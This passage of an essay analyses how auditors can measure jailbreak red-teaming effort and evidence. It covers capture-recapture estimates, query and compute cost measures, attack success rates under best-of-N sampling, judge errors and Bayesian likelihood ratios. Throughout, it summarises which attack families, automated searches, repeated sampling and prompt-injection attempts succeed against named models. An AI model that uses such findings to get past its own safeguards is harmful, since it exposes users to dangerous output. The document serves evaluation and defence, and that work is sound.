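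Programmers can at least measure some of the effort that goes into testing. Gittens, Lutfiyya and colleagues used a tool to record what share of the code in each of 221 modules of a commercial product ran during testing (*An Empirical Evaluation of System and Regression Testing*). Red teams have no equivalent measure because there is no finite list of possible prompts to check off. They can record hours, queries and methods, which are rougher measures but much better than none.

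Counts of flaws found after release are also hard to compare, because products differ in how many people use them. Pipitone (2009), summarising Fenton and Ohlsson's study in a blog post, hoped that fault density after release might still be a fair way to compare the quality of climate models. Pipitone and Easterbrook later made such a comparison and found that the climate models had few defects for their size. A post on the blog Shape of Code drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, noting that a low defect density is easy to get by not looking very hard for defects. The comparison software included the Apache web server, which has millions of users, whereas a climate model tends to run at a single site.

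### The badness-ometer

A standard set of automated tests avoids some of this trouble, because every product faces the same attacks. Gary McGraw, a software security consultant, thought people still misread the results. *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, McGraw's article for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, discusses tools that run a fixed list of simple attacks against a finished program. A program that fails is in very bad shape, but passing shows only that it withstood those attacks. McGraw called such a tool a badness-ometer, with a scale that runs from "deep trouble" to "who knows" and never reaches "secure".

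Failing is more informative than passing because careless developers can pass by buying the same tool, fixing whatever it reports and doing nothing else. An AI developer can do this with a published list of jailbreak prompts, as Developer B did. Passing a test based on the list is therefore weak evidence of good safety work, but a developer that fails has probably not done even this much, unless it knew about the weakness and decided to accept it.

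In a book excerpt on Princeton CITP's blog, McGraw did recommend these tools for one purpose, which is to let buyers of finished software set a reasonably low bar and reject vendors who fail to meet it. A regulator is in much the same position as these buyers. But McGraw also warned, much as Deming did, that nobody can test quality into a program after writing it.

McGraw was also sceptical of human testers, complaining in a July 2005 magazine column that companies usually hire outside testers at the end of a project, for a short fixed period. The testers find one or two holes, which seems to satisfy most customers, and by then little time or money is left for repairs. If McGraw was right, the number of holes in such a report depends as much on the terms of the testers' contract as on the software.

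Nash (2006), a security consultant writing on a mailing list for programmers, objected that skilled testers do far better than canned tests because they keep up with the latest methods, use attacks like those of real intruders, and consider the whole system in which the software runs. Nash also argued that testing can support modest positive claims, for example that a program resists known automatic attacks. Many businesses need no more than that, since they can tolerate some risk.

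McGraw replied the same day, agreeing with most of this and noting that penetration testing ranked third among the practices recommended in McGraw's own book. But McGraw stood by the main point that testing can show only how bad security is, never how good.

McGraw's claim goes too far. If six capable people attack a system for a month, keep records of what they tried and get nowhere, its owner has learned that breaking in probably takes more than six person-months of skilled work. That is information about how good the security is, though it doesn't prove the system secure. The claim holds up much better for a short test with old methods, which is the kind a hurried developer is most likely to buy.

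### Estimating what two teams missed

Even skilled testers miss an unknown number of flaws. If two teams test the same product separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

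Suppose Team 1 finds 12 flaws and Team 2 finds 10, with 6 in common. Team 1 found six of Team 2's ten flaws, so it apparently finds about 60% of whatever is there. If its 12 flaws are 60% of the total, then

Total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves an estimated four unseen. The estimate is unreliable because the counts are so small. An overlap of five instead of six would raise it to seven, and an overlap of seven would lower it to about two.

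A bigger problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are easier than others, both teams find the easy ones. The overlap then makes the teams look more thorough than they are, so the estimate of the total number of flaws is too low.

Suppose the product has 56 flaws, eight easy to find and 48 hard. Team 1 has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw, and Team 2 has an 80% chance. For each hard flaw, the chances are 10% and 7.5%. On average, Team 1 will find 12 flaws and Team 2 will find 10, with about six in common. These are the same results as before, so the formula again gives about four unseen flaws, but there are actually 40, nearly all of them hard.

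More generally, let a be Team 1's chance of finding a particular flaw and b Team 2's chance, with averages ā and b̄ across all the flaws. If the teams work independently, the estimate tends towards

True total × āb̄ / (āb̄ + Cov(a, b))

The covariance is positive when the flaws that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other, which makes the estimate too low. It can also be negative, as when one team specialises in biology and the other in hacking. They will then have few findings in common however thorough they are, and the estimate will be too high.

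For jailbreaks, a positive covariance seems more likely when two teams have the same assignment, since both can read the same public forums and will probably start with the same methods. An auditor should therefore treat the estimate as close to a minimum. A high estimate of the remaining flaws is a serious warning, but a low one is not much comfort. The auditor would also have to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw, because a strict definition reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

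Security researchers have disagreed about how often independent researchers find the same flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla assumed that every undiscovered vulnerability in a program is equally likely to be found next, reasoning that different researchers probe different parts of the program. When Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list in 2004 that long experience suggested the opposite, Rescorla conceded that the question was open and needed more study. Simon's view has some indirect support from Adams's 1984 finding, cited by Fenton and Neil, that a small proportion of hidden faults causes most of the failures users experience. Faults therefore evidently differ a great deal in how often people run into them.

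### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Rescorla mainly asked whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities was making software safer. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become rarer over time.

Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery in a public database of vulnerabilities, concentrating on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities each. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant downward trend for any of them. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. The data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

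That is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. For Red Hat, the fitted rate fell each quarter by about 0.6 vulnerabilities per quarter, but with so few data points the fall could easily have been due to chance. The database also did not record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla had to infer this from the earliest version listed as affected.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They searched its archived source code to find when each flaw was introduced. Over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

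The decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws, even though the developers had audited the code extensively before the study began. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how discoveries slow down, and only one fitted the data acceptably. Under that model, people had found an estimated 68% of the old flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 in the code.

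Search effort complicates this result too. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports do not record how many people were looking, for how long or with what skill. Fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or less interest in finding them. The code added in version 2.4 had the most reported flaws per line of any version, but it included new security software, which may have attracted more scrutiny. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and found that the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes therefore partly measures how many people were at work, though a surge of flaws could also have brought in more people.

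Later evidence still favours depletion. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became less vulnerable with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Fixing old flaws seems to have made the software more secure without making programmers much better at avoiding new ones.

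AI developers have less chance to benefit from this slow improvement. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code went unchanged for the seven and a half years, so a repair made early was usually still there at the end. An AI developer that trains a new model may lose some of the old repairs and introduce new weaknesses. This is a good reason to retest every earlier jailbreak, as OpenAI does. A long list of jailbreaks fixed in one model is therefore only modest evidence that the next model will have fewer.

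### Judging a product by its history

In 2006 two security specialists debated whether a product's past flaws indicate how secure it is now. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, argued that a long history of bugs should not count against a product in comparisons with others. Christey proposed asking who had audited the software, how extensively, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Christey gave the example of Sendmail, a mail program that was notorious for security holes but whose recent ones were complex and hard to spot.

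Cowan (2006) replied that past vulnerabilities are a very good predictor of future security. In Cowan's view, a product's security changes only in response to an outside change, such as a new maintainer or a developer learning about security, and even then only gradually.

Cowan is probably right that developers' habits persist, but a bare count of flaws is a poor measure of those habits. Christey's questions would improve it. If an expert took months to find the latest hole in one mail program, and someone found the latest hole in another with a well-known trick, each program's count rises by one, but only the second hole gives a buyer much reason to worry about how the developers work.

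## How easy a jailbreak was to find, and how to measure it

An auditor needs to know how much effort it took to find each jailbreak. Testers measure this effort in hours of skilled work, queries to the model, computing or money. A search that looks easy by one measure can look hard by another.

Suppose three people find the same jailbreak in different ways. A specialist's time costs $150 an hour and each query costs two cents:

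| Search | Skilled hours | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student pastes in a published prompt | 0 | 1 | $0.02 |
| A specialist works by hand | 40 | 300 | $6,006 |
| A specialist sets up an automated search and leaves it running | 2 | 20,000 | $700 |

By hours, the automated search was twenty times easier than the manual one. By queries, it was 67 times harder.

### Hours, queries, computing and money

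Hours of expert work are probably closest to what most people mean by difficulty, and the UK AI Security Institute reports many of its results this way. But this measure doesn't account for what the expert already knew. For example, Trajectory Labs' five days of work on safeguards like Fable 5's did not include the time it had spent building its original attack.

Hours are also hard to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's filters, estimated them by dividing the log of red-team traffic into blocks of time and counting the active ones. It used the block length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey. The testers may have overstated their hours, and some of the heavy traffic may have come from programs instead of people. Anthropic later converted 100,000 contest attempts into 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds an attempt, which is plausible for somebody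 pasting in variations but not for somebody thinking hard about each one.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) argues for queries as the main measure of an attacker's effort when outsiders can reach a model only through its developer's servers. Every attack has to query the model, and developers limit queries and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. Outsiders can also count queries exactly, but they can only guess how much computing each one used. However, a query count leaves out work the attacker does elsewhere, which can be most of the work. One automated method in the study needed an average of only 3.9 queries per harmful request, but it could call a second model many times to prepare each query. *Fair ASR* therefore records those calls separately.

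Computing cost puts both kinds of call on one scale. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the "work factor" from computer security, which is the amount of computing it takes to break a system. They add up the floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that an attack uses in the target model, in any model that writes the prompts and in the model that judges the answers. One pass through a model takes roughly

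operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the word fragments that the model reads or writes. They then plot the share of harmful requests an attack has broken against the average computing it has used, and read off the cost of reaching 50%.

The effort needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5, an open model, rose twentyfold from the smallest to the largest of three versions for a demanding attack that needs access to the model's internals. It rose less than threefold for an easy attack that uses ready-made templates, so the largest version added much less protection against people making little effort.

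Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. Within ten queries, the template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of post-training and 90% after the last. A developer that had tested only the earlier version would have overestimated the final version's safety. A jailbreak may therefore be easy to find in the final model even if the developer tested an earlier version competently, although the developer should have repeated the test.

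Measuring a jailbreak by the computation it uses leaves out human thought. A prompt that took a specialist a month to devise uses no more operations than one of the same length that a student copied. A measure in money can include everything, and the research organisation FAR.AI uses one to rank safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But prices change, so an attack that costs $700 this year will probably cost less next year even if the safeguards stay the same.

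### Effort as a distribution

Luck affects all of these measures. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of success. A tester will need 100 attempts on average, with a median of 69, but one tester in ten will succeed within 11 attempts and one in ten will need more than 229. If one tester attacks each of two equally secure models, there is roughly a one in ten chance that one model will take at least twenty times as many attempts to jailbreak as the other.

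Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, accordingly treat the time to a first jailbreak as a random variable. Their automated attacker tried up to ten plans for each harmful task. If S is the number of the first plan that works, the discovery function is

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

or the probability that at least one of the first s plans works. Adding up Dis(s) for s from 1 to 10 gives a model that always breaks on the first plan a score of 10, and one that always breaks on the tenth a score of 1. Both would have an ordinary success rate of 100%.

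If all ten plans fail, the attacker learns only that S is greater than ten. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Similarly, 10a Labs learned from its 20 unsuccessful hours only that a first success would have taken it more than 20 hours, which could mean 21 hours or 2,000.

Leaving out failed searches makes a model look easier to break than it is. Suppose four equally skilled teams test one model. One breaks it after 6 hours, one gives up after 10, one breaks it after 20 and one gives up after 40. The two successes average 13 hours, but that average ignores the 50 hours the other two teams spent. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Talokar and colleagues use, counts each team for as long as it kept searching. At 6 hours, one of four teams succeeds, so the estimated chance that the model survives past 6 hours is 3/4. At 20 hours, one of the two teams still searching succeeds,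 so the estimated chance that it survives past 20 hours is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

Four teams are far too few for a precise estimate. The method also assumes that the teams that gave up were no further from success than those that carried on, which is doubtful if they quit because they ran out of ideas.

A failed search for a jailbreak gives a lower bound on the effort needed to find one, but only for the people who searched and the methods they used. Willison (2026) makes this point about an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to trick it with malicious instructions, warning that somebody with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. When a search succeeds, the effort it took is an upper bound on the minimum needed.

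Ehghaghi and colleagues record the number of queries needed to reach 50% success as infinite if an attack does not reach it within ten, though the true number might be eleven. In one case they conclude that the attack would never reach 50%, however many queries it made. Its success rate had levelled off at about 15%, which gives the conclusion some support, but ten queries is a short search.

### Why attack success rates mislead

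Developers often summarise their tests with an attack success rate, whose name suggests the share of attempts that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually give the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per request.

They set two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities make sense to compare. A medical researcher, for example, would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates accurately measure those quantities.

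Mismatched numbers of attempts violate the first condition. If an attack has an independent chance p of working on each attempt, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer that reports the best of 100 attempts would publish 63% for this attack, while a rival whose model breaks on half of single attempts could publish 50%. The rival's model would look safer, even though a single attempt is fifty times more likely to break it.

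Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison much like this. The inventors of one attack had reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established method. For each request, they had drawn 392 responses using their own attack and picked the most promising, but had drawn only one using the established method. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

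Repeating a request can account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model, 160 requests without a jailbreak, and repeated each one 50 times at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

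The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. An average success rate of 1% could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Making 100 attempts at each request would then succeed on only 1% of requests, not the 63% given by the formula.

To allow for such differences, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If Aₙ is the success rate after n attempts per request, the rate after a larger number N is approximately

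A_N ≈ 1 − (1 − Aₙ)(n/N)^α

Here α, which is estimated from the data, is small when many requests are nearly unbreakable. If jailbreaks have succeeded on 40% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000. If all requests were equally hard, the figure would be over 99%. In tests, Feng and colleagues predicted results at 1,000 attempts from the first 100 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

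Anthropic's figures on prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, also suggest that some cases are much harder than others. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. In one setting, without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the overall success rate would have passed 98% by the twentieth. In a more restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts failed.

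Scoring an attack by the best of many attempts makes sense when the attacker needs only one answer and can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which requires all k attempts to succeed. An attack that works nine times in ten would succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The stricter measure is more relevant to someone who needs a jailbreak to keep working through a long task. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 could not reliably do that.

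Jailbreak success rates are less valid when the test requests are poorly chosen. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used requests that supposedly broke AI companies' rules, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. It reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in that category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline, so a model that answered them had not necessarily failed.

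The judge, usually another AI model, also makes mistakes. Let α now stand for the true success rate, T for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

Tα + F(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the study reports a 46% success rate. On the second, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the study reports 60%. The models are equally safe, and the reported rates differ because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

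Real judges disagree by far more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack based on translation. It succeeded 96% of the time according to a judge that only looks for stock phrases of refusal, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that also considers how specific and convincing the answer is. Of the 50 responses they read from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. They did not check either judge against human labels across all the responses, but 96% is plainly too high.

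A stricter judge also changed the results of a large study of Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used automated attackers to try 7,826 harmful requests, then had five models from different companies review each apparent success. For one attack on Opus 4.8, at least four of the five models confirmed only 15.5% of the apparent successes, which lowered the measured success rate from about 49% to 7.7%.

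Franco also notes that Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts in two kinds of attack, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. In one of them, an automated search that refines its prompts, the success rate was 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. If we count only prompts that got a reply, the rates are 9.7% and 10.1%, so Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage in this attack to declining more often. Still, the rate across all prompts is the better measure of how hard the model was to break, because an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply. The auditor should also ask how many harmless requests went unanswered.

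These problems affect comparisons between rates, but a single working jailbreak still proves that a flaw exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teams often want only that proof.

### Counting distinct flaws

Franco's panel confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8. They all came from four families of attack, and one family produced 667 of them, so they don't represent 1,315 separate flaws. An automated attacker left running for another week would have produced more harmful answers without necessarily revealing anything new.

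One way to count flaws is to sort attacks by type before testing. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, now does this for single-prompt jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) sorts the attacks from a red-teaming contest and examines how common each type was and how often it succeeded. Both figures are needed because a type with many successes may just have been popular with the contestants.

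Types of attack are still only a rough guide to flaws. The family of attacks that produced 667 successes worked on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% of those to Fable 5. On child safety requests, it worked on Fable 5 10.2% of the time. Fixing that weakness would probably take different work from fixing Opus 4.8's weakness in cybersecurity, even though the attack method was the same.

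A more practical test is whether one repair stops both jailbreaks. Suppose testers have 300 successful prompts. The developer retrains its filter to fix the first problem it identifies, and 260 of the prompts stop working. A second repair stops another 35. By this test, the 300 prompts exploited at least three flaws, since the remaining five must rely on at least one that hasn't been fixed.

The number of flaws a developer counts depends on how broad its repairs are. Given 300 jailbreak prompts, a developer that blocks each one word for word would count 300 flaws, while one that refuses every question about chemistry might count one. An auditor should therefore ask for repairs that also stop new variations of the prompts without blocking many harmless requests.

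### Why ease depends on the date

An auditor should record the effort needed to discover a jailbreak separately from the effort needed to repeat it. Suppose a specialist spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak in January and publishes it in March, and in April a student uses it to break the same model in five minutes. The safeguards and the work that went into them before release are the same in both cases. The 40 hours are better evidence about that work, while the five minutes mostly show that the developer had not fixed a published flaw a month later.

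*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a simulation of misuse in which attackers give up after varying amounts of time. Safeguards slow the attackers' progress until somebody releases a universal jailbreak. After that, they progress as fast as they would with no safeguards.

Automation also makes jailbreaks easier to find. In Franco's attacks, an openly available model wrote the prompts without a human expert, and most successes came within one or two rounds of refinement. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) on twelve defences whose inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks designed to get past those defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

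Old methods can also stop working. Franco tried a family of fixed, well-known disguises for harmful requests nearly 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Passing a test of such methods is therefore much less impressive than it once was.

Because attackers improve, it can be hard to tell whether a new model is weaker than the last. Attacks using a single persuasive rewording worked 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.6% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1, but Franco had switched to a newer attacking model between the two tests. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised all success rates, whereas attacks on child safety became less successful under automated search. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5, but measuring the difference would require rerunning the newer attacker on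 Fable 5.

A fair standard for a developer's work before release is what a competent tester could have done with the methods and tools available when the developer settled its safeguards. Benchmarks built on public attacks come close to this. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, first measure how often a model responds safely to ordinary hazardous requests, then apply widely known jailbreaks to the requests and measure again with the same judge:

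Resilience Gap = safe rate without jailbreaks − safe rate with jailbreaks

MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack. This early version of its benchmark covered only open models, which MLCommons did not name, and the text tests used single prompts in English.

The gap is informative only alongside the original safe rate. A model whose safe rate falls from 95% to 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points. A model that falls from 50% to 45% has a gap of only five points, but it gives more than twice as many unsafe answers under attack. Goel and colleagues also took their text prompts from a practice set that developers could already use, so a good score may partly reflect preparation for those prompts.

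## How far one finding should change a judgement of the developer

An auditor who knows how much effort a jailbreak took can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far it should change their opinion of the developer:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the safeguards are weak, divided by its probability if they are strong. Suppose an auditor thinks weak and strong safeguards are equally likely, then sees a result that is four times as probable with weak ones. The odds that the safeguards are weak rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 makes strong safeguards more likely.

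Few people doubt that a flaw can be evidence, but clean results are more controversial. The value of a clean result can sometimes be calculated, so a common view of them is too pessimistic. For example, *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists, but says that current red-teaming can't give concrete assurances of safety or put numbers on risk.

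### Clean results on a fixed set of prompts

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts with the simplest kind of test, in which somebody runs n prompts and counts the harmful answers. Kaur compares a model with an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable model whose rate is lower, usually half as high. If the prompts are independent, the likelihood ratios are

clean result: [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

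exactly one harmful answer: 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

For AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the formulas give these ratios:

| Elevated harm rate | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing none would be surprising and would cut the odds of elevated risk nearly fourteenfold. At a harm rate of 0.01%, both models would probably give no harmful answers, so that result would barely change the odds.

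One harmful answer and a clean result are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. The harmful answer is stronger evidence if the rate is lower, and the clean result is stronger if it is higher. Kaur calculates that at 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer.

That comparison is easy to misread. If the elevated rate is 1%, a single harmful answer is also evidence of safety, because the riskier model would probably have given about five and the safer one between two and three. Kaur acknowledges that the direction of this evidence changes. Below about 0.27%, a single harmful answer counts against the model. So a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

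Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result on as many prompts as the budget allows, which Kaur takes to be 100,000. If the elevated harm rate is one in 100,000, even that result multiplies the odds by only 0.61, which isn't enough to halve them. Summarising or relabelling the same results doesn't raise the ceiling.

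The number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the rate of harm. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The size of the cut a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold cut. That takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

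These numbers depend on assumed harm rates and apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

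Kaur also says the limit would move if someone showed that an adaptive search can find rare harms with effort that grows more slowly than their rarity. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) offer a partial way around the limit in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harm probability of around one in 10,000. If harm is that rare, 500 ordinary samples would all be harmless about 95% of the time.

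This method requires access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful. Both methods weaken Kaur's practical conclusion that testing can't feasibly certify rare harms. They don't refute Kaur's theorem itself, which covers only independent trials at the model's own harm rate.

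Methods that estimate how often a given prompt gets a harmful answer help less with jailbreaks, because attackers choose their prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Why success rates are not enough

The same reasoning applies to human red teams and automated attackers. Let q₁ be the chance that a search finds a flaw if the safeguards are weak, and q₀ the chance if they are strong. The likelihood ratios for one search are

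finding: q₁ / q₀

clean result: (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur illustrates this with an invented red-team campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which makes it as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If a campaign breaks 90% of both, the ratio is 1 whether or not it breaks the model being tested. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five clean results are slightly weaker evidence than one from the original campaign.

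All three campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models. One is useful because it seldom succeeds against safe models, and an attack success rate alone doesn't show this.

In practice, long searches probably do a poor job of distinguishing models that are hard to jailbreak from those that are easy. The UK AI Security Institute found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, but the institute's testers eventually broke both. An auditor who recorded only whether the testers succeeded would see no difference between the models.

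If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators who misuse the framework in their own favour are most likely to do it by counting the prompts separately. The 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public contest were therefore far fewer than 100,000 trials. The true figure is probably closer to the number of contestants who worked separately, and lower still if they shared ideas.

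### From the safeguards to the process

Kaur's calculations are about models, but the critics want to judge the developer's process. The following figures extend the reasoning to the process and are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose an easy finding is one that a competent tester makes within an hour. It has a probability of 0.9 if the safeguards are weak and 0.05 if they are strong, so its likelihood ratio is 18. Suppose also that a weak process produces weak safeguards 70% of the time, and a strong process does so 20% of the time. The probability of an easy finding is then

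weak process: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645

strong process: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

The ratio for the process is 0.645/0.22, or about 2.9. An auditor who started with even odds on the process should now be 94% sure that the safeguards are weak but only 75% sure that the process is. An auditor who started by thinking that one developer in five had a weak process should now put the chance that this developer's process is weak at 42%, so it is still more likely to be strong.

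More proof that the safeguards are weak would hardly help, because even if the auditor were certain of it, the ratio for the process would be only 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, analysed the same structure in court evidence, where a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene, and being at the scene is in turn evidence of guilt. They found that such a chain can't be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is.

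This result holds only if a bad process makes an easily found jailbreak more likely solely by weakening the safeguards. That may be false when testers use a method that has been public for a year, because a developer with a good process would at least have tried that method, even if its safeguards turned out weak in other ways.

Suppose the old method breaks weak safeguards 80% of the time when the process is weak and 30% of the time when the process is strong. If it still breaks strong safeguards 5% of the time under either process, the ratio for the process becomes 0.575/0.10, or about 5.8, well above 3.5. An auditor may therefore learn more about the process by asking why the developer missed a flaw than by collecting more proof that the flaw exists.

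The dependence can also work in the developer's favour. If developers with good processes hire more testers, they will have more findings than other developers with equally good safeguards, and the ratio will fall.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If three releases from one developer each had an easy finding, and the releases were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to 2.9³, or about 24. An auditor who started at even odds would then be 96% sure that the process was weak.

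A developer's releases share staff, training data, filters and often code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company tend to share more mistakes than models from different companies. The study covers wrong answers, not jailbreaks, but shared methods are a plausible cause of both.

Take the extreme case, in which the developer uses the same safeguards in all three releases. They are then weak every time or strong every time. The probability of three easy findings is

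weak process: 0.7 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.510

strong process: 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.146

The ratio is about 3.5 instead of 25. The second and third findings confirm that the safeguards are weak but add little evidence about why. Even if the auditor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer reused its safeguards, the ratio is about 5, because three findings in a row are a sign of reuse. A developer may deserve criticism for continuing to use safeguards after people have broken them, but that is a separate piece of evidence.

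The same problem arises with several jailbreaks in one model. An auditor who multiplied the odds of weak safeguards by 18 for each of six easy jailbreaks would raise them by a factor of about 34 million. If all six exploit the same gap in one filter, the correct factor may be little more than 18.

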